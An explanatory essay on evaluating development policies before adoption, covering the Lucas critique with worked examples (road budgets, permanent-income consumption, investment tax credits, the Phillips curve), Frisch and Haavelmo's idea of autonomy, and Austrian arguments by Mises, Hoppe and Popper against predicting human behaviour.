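# Ex ante evaluation of development policy: unstable parameters, changing behaviour and prediction from decision procedures

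## What does it mean to evaluate a development policy before it is tried?

Ex ante policy evaluation is the attempt to predict a policy's effects before a government adopts it. In development economics, the policy may be a cash payment to poor families, a fuel tax, a road-building programme, or a plan for dividing a national budget among schools, clinics and courts. A ministry choosing between such measures must usually rely only on records from years when nobody had yet adopted them.

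The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes a standard vocabulary for aid agencies, the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024). It defines an ex ante evaluation as one done before an intervention starts, and an ex post evaluation as one done after it is completed. Ex post evaluators ask why a programme succeeded or failed, whether its results will last, and what lessons it offers for other programmes. Governments often want both kinds of evaluation. A Japanese law of 2001 set up advance assessments of proposed regulations, and according to an OECD toolkit for officials (2025), Japan added ex post evaluation to its guidelines in 2017.

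Before a development programme has run, an evaluator has data only on life without it and must infer what would happen with it, whereas an evaluator who studies the programme afterwards has its results and must infer what would have happened without it. Economists call the unobserved situation in each case a counterfactual. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman 2010) gives the example of the outcomes that the same people would have under different tax regimes.

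The inference is harder the further the policy is from anything in the records. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, distinguish between asking whether a programme worked where it ran, by what mechanism it worked, whether it would work somewhere else, and what a programme nobody has ever tried would do. They treat the last question as the fundamental challenge and the reason economists first built causal models. Those who built the early models wanted to use data from the Depression to plan for the years after the Second World War. Ex ante evaluation, as Todd and Wolpin (2020) describe it in *The Best of Both Worlds*, also covers untried changes to an existing programme, such as a higher payment or a different eligibility rule.

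### Forecasts and conditional predictions

Suppose a ministry has records of how much each of several hundred districts spent on its roads in a given year and what condition the roads were in afterwards, measured on an index. A forecaster can use the records to estimate the condition of the roads next year if everything goes on as before. An analyst advising the minister must instead estimate what condition the roads would be in if the ministry changed the budget. The analyst's estimate is a conditional prediction, which states what the outcome would be if a given policy were adopted.

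Records that support good forecasts can still mislead an analyst about what a policy would do. Suppose districts with good engineers tend to win bigger budgets, and good engineers also build better roads. A forecast of good roads in districts with big budgets will then mostly be right, but partly because of the engineers. If the ministry gives the same budget to another district, that district won't get the engineers too, so its roads may not be as good.

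Heckman and Pinto (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, express the difference in symbols. Let $Y$ be the condition of the roads, $X$ the budget, and $U$ everything else that matters, including the engineers, with $Y = \beta X + U$. Among districts that happen to have budget $x$, the average condition is

$$E(Y \mid X = x) = \beta x + E(U \mid X = x),$$

and the last term picks up the engineers. If instead the ministry sets the budget at $x$ for districts in general, without altering anything in $U$, the average is $\beta x + E(U)$. Only $\beta$ measures what the money does. (Statisticians call the first quantity a "conditional expectation", which is an unlucky overlap of words, since it is the forecaster's quantity and not the conditional prediction that the analyst needs.)

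Careful research design can deal with differences between engineers. For instance, the ministry could allocate budgets by lottery, so that good and bad engineers are equally likely to win. But even a perfect estimate of $\beta$ can mislead if people change how they decide when the policy changes. The American macroeconomist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that they do, and that a model's success at short-term forecasting is therefore no evidence that it can evaluate policies.

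### A coefficient that moves

The lottery makes a convenient example, because it removes the problem of the engineers and leaves the other one in plain view. Each year the ministry draws lots, and a few lucky districts receive extra road money, some more and some less. An analyst collects the results and fits a straight line:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X.$$

Here $X$ is the extra money and $Y$ is again the condition of the roads. Both are variables, which means they differ between districts and years. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are parameters, which the analyst holds fixed while the variables change. The parameter $\alpha$ is the condition of the roads with no extra money, and $\beta$ is the improvement from each unit of extra money. Extra money is exogenous, meaning that its value is set outside the model, here by the ministry and its lottery. The condition of the roads is endogenous, meaning that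 the model determines it.

The past data give $\beta = 0.5$. The government is now considering a new policy of giving every district 10 extra units every year. The analyst multiplies 10 by 0.5 and predicts that the index will rise by 5.

The government adopts the policy and the index rises by 2. The policy change has lowered the coefficient to 0.2.

To see how that could happen, look at what the line leaves out. Between the ministry's money and the finished road stands a district official, who decides how much of the money to spend on the road and how much to pocket. Under the lottery there were few winners, auditors visited all of them, and officials put half of the extra money into the roads. Once every district receives money, the same auditors can reach only a fraction of them. The officials know this, and now put in a fifth. A fuller model therefore needs two equations, with $R$ for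 the money that actually reaches the road:

$$R = sX, \qquad Y = \alpha + gR.$$

The first equation is the official's decision rule. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, define a decision rule as a function that takes a person's incentives and perceptions and returns an action. Here, $s$ reflects the official's view of the auditors. The second equation describes the engineering relationship in which each unit spent on a road improves the index by $g$, which for simplicity is 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = \alpha + gsX$. The analyst's $\beta$ was therefore $g$ times $s$, or 1 times 0.5 under the lottery and 1 times 0.2 afterwards.

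The analyst's line is a reduced form, an estimated relationship between observed variables that does not model the decisions behind it. A structural parameter stays the same under the policy change the government is considering. In the example, $g$ is structural and $s$ is not.

"Structural" is a relative term, though, and that is easy to forget. In the original usage, as Heckman explains, a relationship is structural with respect to a particular class of policies, and economists can use it to predict the effects of policies in that class. If the ministry merely drew a few more winners each year, and the auditors could still visit them all, $s$ would stay at 0.5 and the analyst's simple line would predict perfectly well. In the other direction, even $g$ may not be safe. If every district buys asphalt in the same month, its price may rise, and a unit of money will then repair less road than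 it used to. No parameter is structural against every policy anyone could think of. (Usage has also loosened over the years. Many economists now say "structural" of any fully specified economic model, and "reduced form" of almost any statistical estimate made without one.)

The drop from 0.5 to 0.2 comes from a change in officials' behaviour, not from diminishing returns. Roads may well improve less with the tenth unit of money than with the first, but that relationship is fixed, and an analyst with enough variation in past budgets could estimate it by fitting a curve instead of a line. Under the lottery, a district that won 10 units gained 5. The same 10 units bring less under the new policy because officials behave differently.

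### Where the instability comes from

A model of a whole developing economy contains many such coefficients, and other things besides policy can change them. Castañeda and Guerrero list three sources of parameter instability. External shocks, such as a natural disaster or a jump in food or energy prices, change the circumstances in which people decide. Changes within the economy, such as financial crises, technological breakthroughs, institutional reforms and cultural shifts, can do the same. The policy itself may also change the rules by which workers choose how hard to work, households how much to save, or firms how much to invest.

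An earthquake or a banking crisis can ruin any prediction, including a plain forecast. But it will often distort the predictions for all the rival policies in much the same way, so a minister who only needs to know which policy is better may still get the right answer. When the instability comes from the policy itself, however, each option may shift the parameters by a different amount. A coefficient of 0.5 might stay the same under one reform, fall to 0.2 under another and rise to 0.7 under a third, and an analyst who uses 0.5 for all of them could easily rank them in the wrong order. Existing data also include past earthquakes but not the response to a policy that nobody has tried. Castañeda and Guerrero concentrate on instability caused by the policy, which is also the subject here.

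Castañeda and Guerrero give the example of a new tax on fuel. The tax raises the price, so people buy less fuel, and an analyst can estimate how much less from old data on prices and consumption. But the tax may also change how people see the world. Some may take it as a sign of hard times coming and start to save. Others may begin to care more about the environment. Or anger at the tax may spread from person to person until drivers organise a boycott, a slower process that Castañeda and Guerrero call social learning and later make central to a model. In each case, consumption falls further than the old relationship between price and consumption would suggest.

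### Why more of the same data would not help

A bigger sample from the lottery would not correct the failed prediction. Suppose the first years of the lottery gave an estimate of 0.5, with a margin of error of 0.2 either way. The prediction for 10 extra units is then a rise of between 3 and 7. With a hundred times as many records, the margin shrinks about tenfold, to 0.02, and the prediction narrows to between 4.8 and 5.2. The right answer under the new policy is still 2, so the extra data only make the analyst more confident in a wrong prediction.

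The estimate was correct. Under the lottery, $\beta$ was 0.5, and more years of lottery data would only have made the estimate more precise. Lucas says explicitly that his complaint is about the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it, not about errors in estimating the structure before the change. Statistical theory can help with those errors, but adding more records from the old policy is not enough to show what the structure will be under the new one.

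Ministry records of how much money reached the roads might be more useful. With them, the analyst could estimate $g$ and $s$ separately, and would at least know that the doubtful number was the officials' share and not the engineering. A trial that gave the money to every district of one province, without adding auditors, would be better still. Both would provide evidence about the part of the relationship that the new policy might change.

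Old data alone are sometimes enough to predict the effect of a new policy, as an example from Todd and Wolpin shows. A government with no welfare programme wants to know how many unmarried mothers would stop working if it paid a benefit to those without a job. In an illustration with invented figures, a woman has 100 a month from other sources and could earn 300, so she has 400 if she works and 100 if she does not. A benefit of 80 would change that to 400 or 180. No woman in the records has received the benefit, but some have 180 from other sources and could earn 220, so they already choose between 400 and 180. The analyst can estimate the programme's effect by looking at how many of those women work and repeating the comparison for women in other circumstances.

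The method depends on two assumptions about the women. Their unobserved tastes for work must not vary systematically with their wages and other income, and they must value 80 from the welfare office the same as 80 from anywhere else. Todd and Wolpin show what happens if the second assumption is false. Suppose living on welfare carries a stigma, so that some women would rather go without the money than claim it. Nobody in the old records faced that stigma, so the records cannot be used to estimate its size, and the prediction will be off unless there is good evidence on it from elsewhere.

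The welfare prediction can succeed where the road prediction failed because what mattered for it stayed the same when the policy was introduced, not because there was more data. Heckman and Pinto quote a 1921 remark by the economist Frank Knight that there is a problem of knowledge only because the future differs from the past, and a hope of solving it only because the future resembles the past. An analyst who has only the past to work with therefore needs to know what has to stay constant for a prediction to hold, and how to tell before the policy is in place whether it will.

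## Why can a relationship estimated under one policy fail under another?

Economists who advised governments in the 1960s and early 1970s assumed that the parameters of their macroeconomic models stayed constant. These models describe a whole economy through a few totals, such as consumption, investment and the price level. Economists used them both to forecast the next few quarters and to compare policies. Lucas thought the models forecast well but were worthless for comparing policies.

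### The framework that Lucas attacked

Lucas writes the usual approach as a single equation:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ contains the endogenous variables in year $t$, and $x_t$ contains the exogenous ones, including tax rates and the government's other instruments. Random shocks are represented by $\varepsilon_t$, and $\theta$ contains the parameters, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists first choose the form of $F$, then estimate $\theta$ from past data.

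In this framework, a policy is a sequence of future values for the government's instruments. To compare two policies, an analyst puts each sequence into $F$, runs the model forward with the estimated $\theta$, and checks which gives better results, for instance in average inflation and unemployment. The only hard step in this framework is estimating $\theta$, since evaluating a policy after that only requires calculation.

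The calculation is sound only if $\theta$ stays the same whichever sequence the government picks. Lucas doubts that it will, because most of the equations inside $F$ are decision rules, and decision rules depend on what people expect. For example, there is no best number of machines for a firm to buy if future taxes and prices might follow any path at all. To derive the firm's decision rule, an economist has to assume how the firm expects taxes and prices to behave, and $\theta$ then includes those expectations. Anyone who holds $\theta$ fixed while changing the tax system is assuming, usually without saying so, that firms will go on expecting the old one.

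Lucas's replacement has two equations. The government follows a policy rule,

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t),$$

in which $\lambda$ stands for the numbers that define the rule (how sharply a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises, for example) and $\eta_t$ for random departures from it. The rest of the economy follows

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

The parameters of behaviour now depend on the policy rule. When a government changes $\lambda$, its instruments take different values, and people also change how they respond to those values. In the road example, $\lambda$ would include the chance that an auditor visits a district, and $\theta$ would include the officials' share $s$.

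The economist therefore has to estimate the function $\theta(\lambda)$, which describes how the parameters $\theta$ change with the policy rule $\lambda$. This is a much bigger task than estimating one set of parameter values. If a country has kept to one policy rule for thirty years, its data cover only one point of that function.

### The syllogism and its premises

Lucas says his whole essay develops one syllogism. The structure of an econometric model consists of people's optimal decision rules. These rules vary systematically with the behaviour of taxes, prices, incomes and other series relevant to their decisions. Therefore, any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of the model.

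The structure consists of optimal decision rules only if people do the best they can with what they know and the model's equations describe the resulting choices. Some equations in any macro model do not describe optimal choices. The engineering coefficient $g$ in the road example did not depend on anyone's expectations, and neither does the rule of a household that saves a tenth of its income out of habit and never reconsiders.

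The claim that decision rules vary systematically with the relevant series also requires that people notice when a series begins to behave differently, that the future matters to their decision, and that they revise their rules in some regular way.

The conclusion, which covers "any change in policy", seems a little stronger than the premises allow. A change that affects no series relevant to anyone's decisions would leave every decision rule unchanged. The syllogism also doesn't establish how far parameters will move, and a minister can ignore a move from 0.50 to 0.49. Whether the critique matters for a particular policy therefore depends on magnitudes, and Lucas's three examples are useful mainly because they supply some.

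The examples rest on an assumption that the syllogism doesn't need. To calculate how a decision rule will change, Lucas has to specify what people expect. He uses rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities in the model. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) argue in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, a history of how other economists responded, that rational expectations are one possible solution to the problem and that the critique does not imply them. In the road example, the district officials could see that audits had become rarer without a model of the economy.

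### Consumption

The first example concerns household spending. Milton Friedman had proposed in 1957 that households spend in proportion to their permanent income, meaning the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven one they actually expect. Lucas defines it as

$$y^p_t = (1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\beta^i E_t(y_{t+i}),$$

where $E_t$ marks a forecast made with what the household knows in year $t$, and $\beta$ is the weight it gives to income a year away compared with income now. (The letters are a nuisance here. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient on road money, and Lucas is about to use $\lambda$ again for something other than a policy rule.)

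An econometrician can't observe the household's forecasts and needs something observable to put in their place. John Muth had worked out what to use when income is the sum of a slowly drifting part and a temporary part and the household sees only the total. The best forecast of income in any future year is then a weighted average of current and past incomes, in which the weight shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ for each year further back. With $\lambda = 0.6$ the weights are 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on. Putting this forecast into the definition of permanent income gives the consumption equation

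$$c_t = k(1-\beta)y_t + k\beta(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\lambda^j y_{t-j} + u_t,$$

where $k$ is the share of permanent income that the household spends and $u_t$ is a random term. An econometrician who watched such a household for many years would find that the equation fitted well, even after hitting on it by trial and error.

Now the government announces that it will pay the household an extra amount $\bar{x}$ every year from now on, and the household believes it. Permanent income rises by $\bar{x}$ at once, so spending rises by $k\bar{x}$ at once. An analyst who relies on the old equation adds $\bar{x}$ to this year's income and forecasts a first-year rise of

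$$k\bar{x}\,[(1-\beta) + \beta(1-\lambda)] = k\bar{x}\,(1-\beta\lambda).$$

With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the first-year forecast is 0.43 of the true response. This share rises to 0.66 in the second year, 0.79 in the third and 0.93 in the fifth. The rise is gradual because expected future income in the equation is calculated from an average of past income, and the new payments take years to be reflected in that average. The household already knows about the future payments because the government has told it.

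The error disappears over time in this case, but Lucas shows that it can persist. If the payment instead grows by 2 per cent a year, the household knows that bigger payments are coming and spends some of them in advance, so its spending is higher by about 1.61 for each unit of the current payment (taking $k = 1$). The old equation gives about 0.97 in the long run, so the forecast settles at 60 per cent of the true effect.

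Lucas also considers payments that vary at random from year to year around an average of zero. They leave average spending unchanged but make income noisier, so a sensible household gives less weight to any one year's income. Suppose the payments raise the variance of temporary income fourfold. By Muth's formula, $\lambda$ rises from 0.6 to about 0.77, and the coefficient itself changes, with the household's first-year response to an extra unit of income falling from 0.43 to 0.27.

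Whether the old equation still predicts a household's behaviour depends on what the household knows about the new policy and when it learns it. If it knows nothing of the policy and takes the extra money for an ordinary good year, it will behave as the equation predicts. But Lucas warns that when a policy works by fooling people, an economist can't say how they will revise their view of their permanent income, and so has no particular reason to trust the old equation.

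### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much investment such measures produce, and Lucas considered their work an example of conditional forecasting at its best. Their method treated every tax change as permanent. But governments often used the credit to fight recessions, and for that it has to be temporary, so that firms buy equipment sooner, before the credit expires.

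To see how much this matters, take a machine that costs 1 and a credit worth a fraction $\psi$ of the price. A firm that buys this year receives $\psi_t$, which is worth $(1+r)\psi_t$ in next year's money if $r$ is the cost of capital. By next year a fraction $\delta$ of the machine has worn out. The remaining $1-\delta$ is worth only what a buyer would pay for the same amount of new equipment after claiming next year's credit. An expected credit next year therefore reduces the value of today's machine, and the amount of capital that firms want varies in proportion to

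$$(1+r)\psi_t - (1-\delta)E_t(\psi_{t+1}).$$

If firms believe the credit is permanent, they expect next year's credit to equal this year's, and the expression equals $(r+\delta)\psi$. Lucas takes $r = 0.14$ and $\delta = 0.15$ from Hall and Jorgenson, so the expression equals $0.29\psi$.

Now suppose that the credit switches on and off at random. Let $q$ be the probability that a credit which is off this year will be on next year, and $p$ the probability that one which is on will stay on. When the credit is on, firms expect $p\psi$ next year, and when it is off they expect $q\psi$. Subtracting the value of the expression in an "off" year from its value in an "on" year gives the jump in desired capital when the credit appears:

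$$[\,1 + r + (q-p)(1-\delta)\,]\,\psi.$$

Lucas compares two temporary regimes with the permanent one.

| What firms expect | $q$ | $p$ | Jump, as a multiple of $\psi$ | Ratio to the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once offered | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | 6.9 |

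An analyst who had correctly measured the effect of a permanent credit would underestimate the jump in investment from a temporary one by a factor of four to seven. Part of the jump occurs because firms delay investment in years without a credit while they wait for the next one. In the five-year regime, this delay accounts for 0.17 of the 1.31 jump. Compared with a country that never offers a credit, investment in a year with a credit responds by 1.14, about four times the response to a permanent credit.

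The ratios are rough. Lucas assumes that firms reach the capital stock they want within a year, and says that a more realistic delay would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat. He also doesn't claim to have measured the effect of the actual credit that the United States introduced in 1962. That would require knowing what rule firms thought the government was following, and the credit was too new for anyone to know.

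### The Phillips curve

The third example, the Phillips curve, had the most at stake politically. It relates inflation to unemployment, and in the data up to the late 1960s unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation, and simulations with the big econometric models supported this conclusion. Lucas builds a small model economy, with output in place of unemployment, in which the same pattern would appear in the data but the conclusion would be false.

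Sellers in this economy trade in many separate markets. Each wants to produce more when the price in that market has risen compared with prices elsewhere, and has no reason to when all prices have risen together. But a seller sees only the local price. Measured in logarithms, so that differences are roughly percentages, it is

$$p_{it} = p_t + z_{it},$$

where $p_t$ is the general price level and $z_{it}$ is what is special to market $i$. Sellers expect the general price level to be $\bar{p}_t$, and their uncertainty about it has variance $\sigma^2$ (the average squared deviation from what they expect). The local part has variance $\tau^2$.

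A seller who finds the local price 10 per cent higher than expected has to guess how much of the rise is local. The best guess is a fraction $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of it. If $b$ measures how strongly sellers respond to a relative price, then output in the whole economy differs from its normal level $y^n_t$ by

$$y_t - y^n_t = b\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(p_t - \bar{p}_t).$$

Let $\tau^2 = 1$. When $\sigma^2$ is also 1, the fraction is 0.5, and the seller treats 5 of the 10 per cent as a real improvement. If the government then manages demand more erratically and $\sigma^2$ rises to 4, the fraction falls to 0.2, and the seller responds to only 2 of the 10. The coefficient falls by exactly as much as in the road example, although nobody here is pocketing anything. It falls because sellers have learned that a high price is now more likely to reflect only inflation.

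A steady increase in inflation makes the relationship fail in a different way. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent, $b = 1$ and the fraction is 0.5. In a year when inflation happens to reach 6 per cent, output is 2 per cent above normal. An econometrician finds a dependable link between inflation and output, and the government decides to keep inflation at 6 per cent every year. Once sellers expect 6 per cent, the surprise is zero and output returns to normal. This happens even if the slope stays the same, because $\bar{p}_t$ has changed, and the econometrician had included it in the constant term.

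Economists had tested for a permanent trade-off by adding lagged inflation to the equation and summing the coefficients, but Lucas shows why this test was invalid. If 0.6 of any year's inflation tends to carry over into the next, and sellers know this, they expect this year's inflation to be 0.6 of last year's. The fitted equation then has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. The sum is 0.2, so the econometrician reports that each extra point of permanent inflation permanently raises output by 0.2 per cent, when the true effect is zero. The sum depends on how persistent inflation was in the past.

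The paper's timing helped it. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Lucas presented a first draft in April 1973. American inflation reached 12 per cent in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9 per cent soon afterwards, a combination nobody could have predicted from the old curve. The episode fits Lucas's account but doesn't establish it, since other things were happening too, and economists such as Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder looked for other causes.

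### Good forecasts from a bad guide

If $\theta$ were fixed, a good forecasting record would be excellent evidence that a model could evaluate policies. Random shocks would be the only source of error, and small errors over the next quarter would mean small errors in long simulations too. Lucas admits that the forecasts were good but denies that the forecasters got them by treating $\theta$ as fixed.

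Lucas points to three habits of economic forecasters that make sense if the parameters of their equations change over time. They ignored data from before 1947, although with fixed parameters more data can only help, and the extreme years of the Depression and the war should have been especially informative. They re-estimated their equations repeatedly. And when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters in a row, they lowered its constant term by the average error before making the next forecast.

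Lucas describes the practice with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which the parameters take a random step each period:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \zeta_{t+1}.$$

Suppose the parameter takes a random step each quarter, typically of size 0.01. For a forecaster who keeps re-estimating it, these steps add only about 0.01 of uncertainty about next quarter's value. After 100 quarters, however, the typical distance from today's value is 0.1, and it keeps growing without limit. Short-term forecasts can therefore be excellent even though a simulation of the distant future is uninformative.

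Even without drift, forecasting success is weak evidence that a relationship will hold under another policy. If one economist believes that the slope of the Phillips curve is 0.5 under every policy, and another believes that it is 0.5 only under the present policy, their forecasts will be identical as long as the policy stays the same. Twenty years of accurate predictions would favour neither of them. Only a change of policy could show which of them is right, and only if they kept their original estimates instead of refitting. Economists later used past policy changes to test the critique.

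Behaviour can change too quickly for an old model to be useful even for a few quarters. Some advisers who accepted that long simulations were useless hoped otherwise, a hope Lucas calls "both false and misleading". His counterexample is a temporary surcharge on income tax. If the household from the consumption example, with $k = 1$, loses 100 this year and knows that the tax will then lapse, its permanent income falls by $(1-\beta)$ times 100, so it cuts its spending by 5. The old equation predicts a cut of 43, so it is wrong in the first year. Even where behaviour does change slowly, an adviser who looks only a few quarters ahead leaves out the eventual harm. The fitted Phillips curves roughly predicted the start of the inflation of the time but missed the adverse shift in the curve that followed.

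### Which policies can anyone evaluate?

Lucas thought an economist could still predict the response to a change in the policy rule if the government discussed the change openly and people understood it, because the economist could then work out what people would expect. If the government instead makes a series of decisions that follow no announced pattern, people learn of the change gradually, and may notice only that things have become less predictable. Their behaviour will still change, but in a way that no econometrician can forecast. He ended by advising policy makers to tell citizens about their plans if they want to predict how citizens will respond.

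Lucas says he knows of no proof that fixed rules work better than the judgement of officials, and this argument does not provide one. A wise official free to use their own judgement might do better than any rule, but nobody could show this in advance from data.

The condition is hard to meet for the policies that ex ante evaluators most often face. If no country has tried a development programme, people cannot have learned from experience how it works. Even if its rules are public, a farmer who has never dealt with the ministry may not understand them. Lucas met the same difficulty with the 1962 tax credit, even though it was aimed at corporations with accountants.

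### Autonomy before Lucas

Economists worried about such relationships long before 1976. In the 1930s Jan Tinbergen built statistical models of the business cycle for the League of Nations, and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum about them, *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938). Frisch thought the work might be the most important advance in its field in recent years, but he objected that Tinbergen more or less took for granted that relations fitted to data were of the same nature as the relations of theory. As Goutsmedt and colleagues explain, Frisch called a system of equations autonomous if one equation could change while the others stayed the same. An economist can use such a system to simulate a policy, because changing the equation that describes the policy does not change the others.

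His compatriot Trygve Haavelmo adopted the term. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would yield an accurate relationship between the gas pedal's position and the car's speed, which a driver could use to hold a chosen speed. But this relationship could fail as soon as any part of the car changed, so it has little autonomy. The laws of friction have a great deal of autonomy because they hold whatever happens in the rest of the car. Haavelmo calls a relationship that combines several others confluent, and it can never be more autonomous than those it combines. The road analyst's coefficient was confluent because it was the product of $g$ and $s$.

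In another of Haavelmo's examples, prices rise in proportion to the excess of bank lending over household saving. A higher interest rate reduces this excess by discouraging borrowing and encouraging saving. For some years, the banks start to raise the interest rate whenever lending exceeds saving. Prices and interest rates therefore rise together in a fixed proportion, but only while the banks keep this habit. An analyst who used that proportion to guide policy would expect a higher interest rate to push prices up, when it would actually slow their rise by reducing the excess.

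In this example, households and firms keep the same decision rules when the banks change theirs. The fitted relationship fails because it depended partly on the banks' old policy. Haavelmo's remedy is to use the separate equations for saving and investment instead. Lucas's argument gives reason to doubt those equations too. In Haavelmo's model, firms borrow more when prices have been rising because they expect prices to rise further. If the banks adopted a policy of stopping every price rise, firms would no longer have reason to expect this.

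Jacob Marschak, writing in 1953, and Tinbergen, in 1956, recognised that a policy could alter the structure of the economy, but Goutsmedt and colleagues report that they too expected this to be infrequent. Lucas thought it normally happened when a policy changed. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, finds that economists largely neglected Haavelmo's discussion of autonomy until Lucas made the subject a major concern again, and that Lucas credited Marschak and ignored Haavelmo.

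In between, the idea still came up among economists concerned with poor countries. In the printed discussion from a *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker says that an unchanged parameter may be the link between the past and a new economic regime, rather than the average value of $y$ that used to go with a given $x$. Tjalling Koopmans then complains that the summary just given left out the autonomy of individual equations.

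Haavelmo shows that two equations can have the same form and fit the same data, yet one can still hold after a change of policy while the other fails. He says no formal method can identify which one is autonomous, so economists have to judge from general experience, and he calls the construction of autonomous relations an art. He was hopeful that economists would find some that were both simple and constant, whereas Ludwig von Mises denied that human behaviour contained any constant relations.

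## Is human behaviour constant enough to be predicted at all?

Mises belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which reasons from the choices of individual people and distrusts mathematical and statistical models. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, published in 1962, fourteen years before Lucas's paper, he wrote that in human action there are "no constant relations between any factors". A physicist who measures how far a spring stretches under a weight can use the figure again tomorrow, but on Mises's view an economist who finds that households spent 80 per cent of their extra income in 1955 has learned only a fact about those households in that year. Mises therefore counted statistics as a branch of history and called econometrics "a childish play with figures".

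As Hoover notes in *The Methodology of Econometrics* (2005), a tradition that includes John Stuart Mill, Alfred Marshall and Lionel Robbins held that social life is too complicated, and people too capricious, to produce lasting relationships between economic variables. This looks like a factual claim that evidence might settle. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German follower of Mises, tried instead to prove by logic alone that nobody can do causal research on human action. If the proof works, nobody can use an estimated model to evaluate a policy in advance, however good the data.

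### The constancy principle

Hoppe's *Critique of Causal-Scientific Social Research*, which appeared in German in 1983 and in English in 2025, began as a comparison of statistical techniques for finding causes in social data. Hoppe gave up the comparison when he concluded that none of the techniques could work.

His example is an ordinary regression equation,

$$Y = a + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + e,$$

in which $Y$ might be a household's spending, $X_1$ its income, $X_2$ the number of children and $e$ an error that averages zero. A researcher can treat the estimated values of $b_1$ and $b_2$ as a description of one set of past data. Hoppe has no objection to that, but he thinks it makes the equation nearly worthless, since a computer can produce any number of such descriptions. In practice, researchers treat the equation as a hypothesis about households in general, which new data could refute.

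Suppose that one survey gives $b_1 = 0.8$ and a later one gives 0.6. If each equation only describes its own survey, both are correct and the difference needs no explanation. A researcher who took the first equation as a general hypothesis will conclude that it was false and look for something that differed between the surveys, such as access to credit. Hoppe points out that this search makes sense only if equal causes always have equal effects, so that different effects must have different causes. He calls this the principle of constancy, and no observation could refute it, because a researcher who finds different effects can always suppose that the causes differed in some undiscovered way. Hoppe follows Immanuel Kant in treating the principle as something the mind brings to experience. He accepts it for the objects of natural science, but argues that nobody can apply it to human action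 without contradiction, because people learn.

### The argument from learning

The economist Karl-Friedrich Israel turned this argument against modern macroeconomics in *Modern Monetary Policy Evaluation and the Lucas Critique* (2015). In a shorter article for the Mises Institute, *The "Lucas Critique" Is Misesian at its Core*, he combines it with an argument by the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Together they amount to this:

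1. What people do depends on what they know.
2. People learn, so what they know changes.
3. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in the future.
4. Therefore, nobody can predict scientifically what people will do.

Israel concludes that a change in behaviour can always make a model that has worked well so far fail, and that the Lucas critique applies to every econometric model.

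That action depends on knowledge is hard to deny. The district officials in the road example put less money into the roads because they knew the auditors were overstretched. But not all knowledge affects every action. A farmer who learns that Jupiter has moons will plant the same maize as before. The premise supports the conclusion only for actions that depend on something people are likely to learn.

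Hoppe defends the claim that people learn with an argument that is meant to hold whatever the evidence. Anyone who tries to persuade an opponent that people cannot learn is trying to teach the opponent something, and so assumes that the opponent can learn. This seems right, but it shows only that people can learn, not that the officials will learn anything this year that changes how they treat road money. Hoppe also says that nobody can know in advance whether a person will learn anything between two dates. If the officials don't, the old coefficient will hold, although Hoppe would call that an accident.

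Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that people cannot predict future knowledge, because if they could work out today what they will discover tomorrow, they would have discovered it today. He directed the book at Marxists and others who believed that history follows laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* also describes his more formal argument that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results, and so no society can predict its own future knowledge.

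Not everyone accepts this, even on the Austrian side. *Popper and the Course of History*, an article published by the Mises Institute, argues that Popper relies on a definition to make his case. He defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. This definition implies that nobody has such knowledge now, but it can't establish that there will be any. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know answers they don't know. People will surely go on making unexpected discoveries, as the article accepts, but that is a conjecture from past experience, not a matter of logic.

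The argument has another gap, which matters more for policy evaluation. Popper's claim concerns knowledge that is new to everybody, but most of what people learn when a policy changes is already known to someone else. The ministry knew before the officials did that its auditors would have to cover every district. In the same way, a teacher can often predict what a class will know by the end of term. Hoppe replies that other people may learn from what the analyst is going to learn, and the analyst can't predict that. They may, but what the analyst learns next probably won't affect how much road money an official decides to steal.

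The conclusion is also stronger than the premises allow. Hoppe describes the view he rejects as the claim that everyone already knows everything they will ever know and always acts in the same pattern. That view is false, but it follows only that something about future behaviour is not fixed. Popper drew a narrower conclusion. In a passage quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says his argument does not rule out testing economic theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. He says it rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the outcome.

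That restriction affects some development policies much more than others. The benefits of a new crop research institute depend almost entirely on what its scientists discover, so Popper's argument applies fully to them. School attendance in the first year of a programme of cash payments to poor families probably depends much less on future discoveries.

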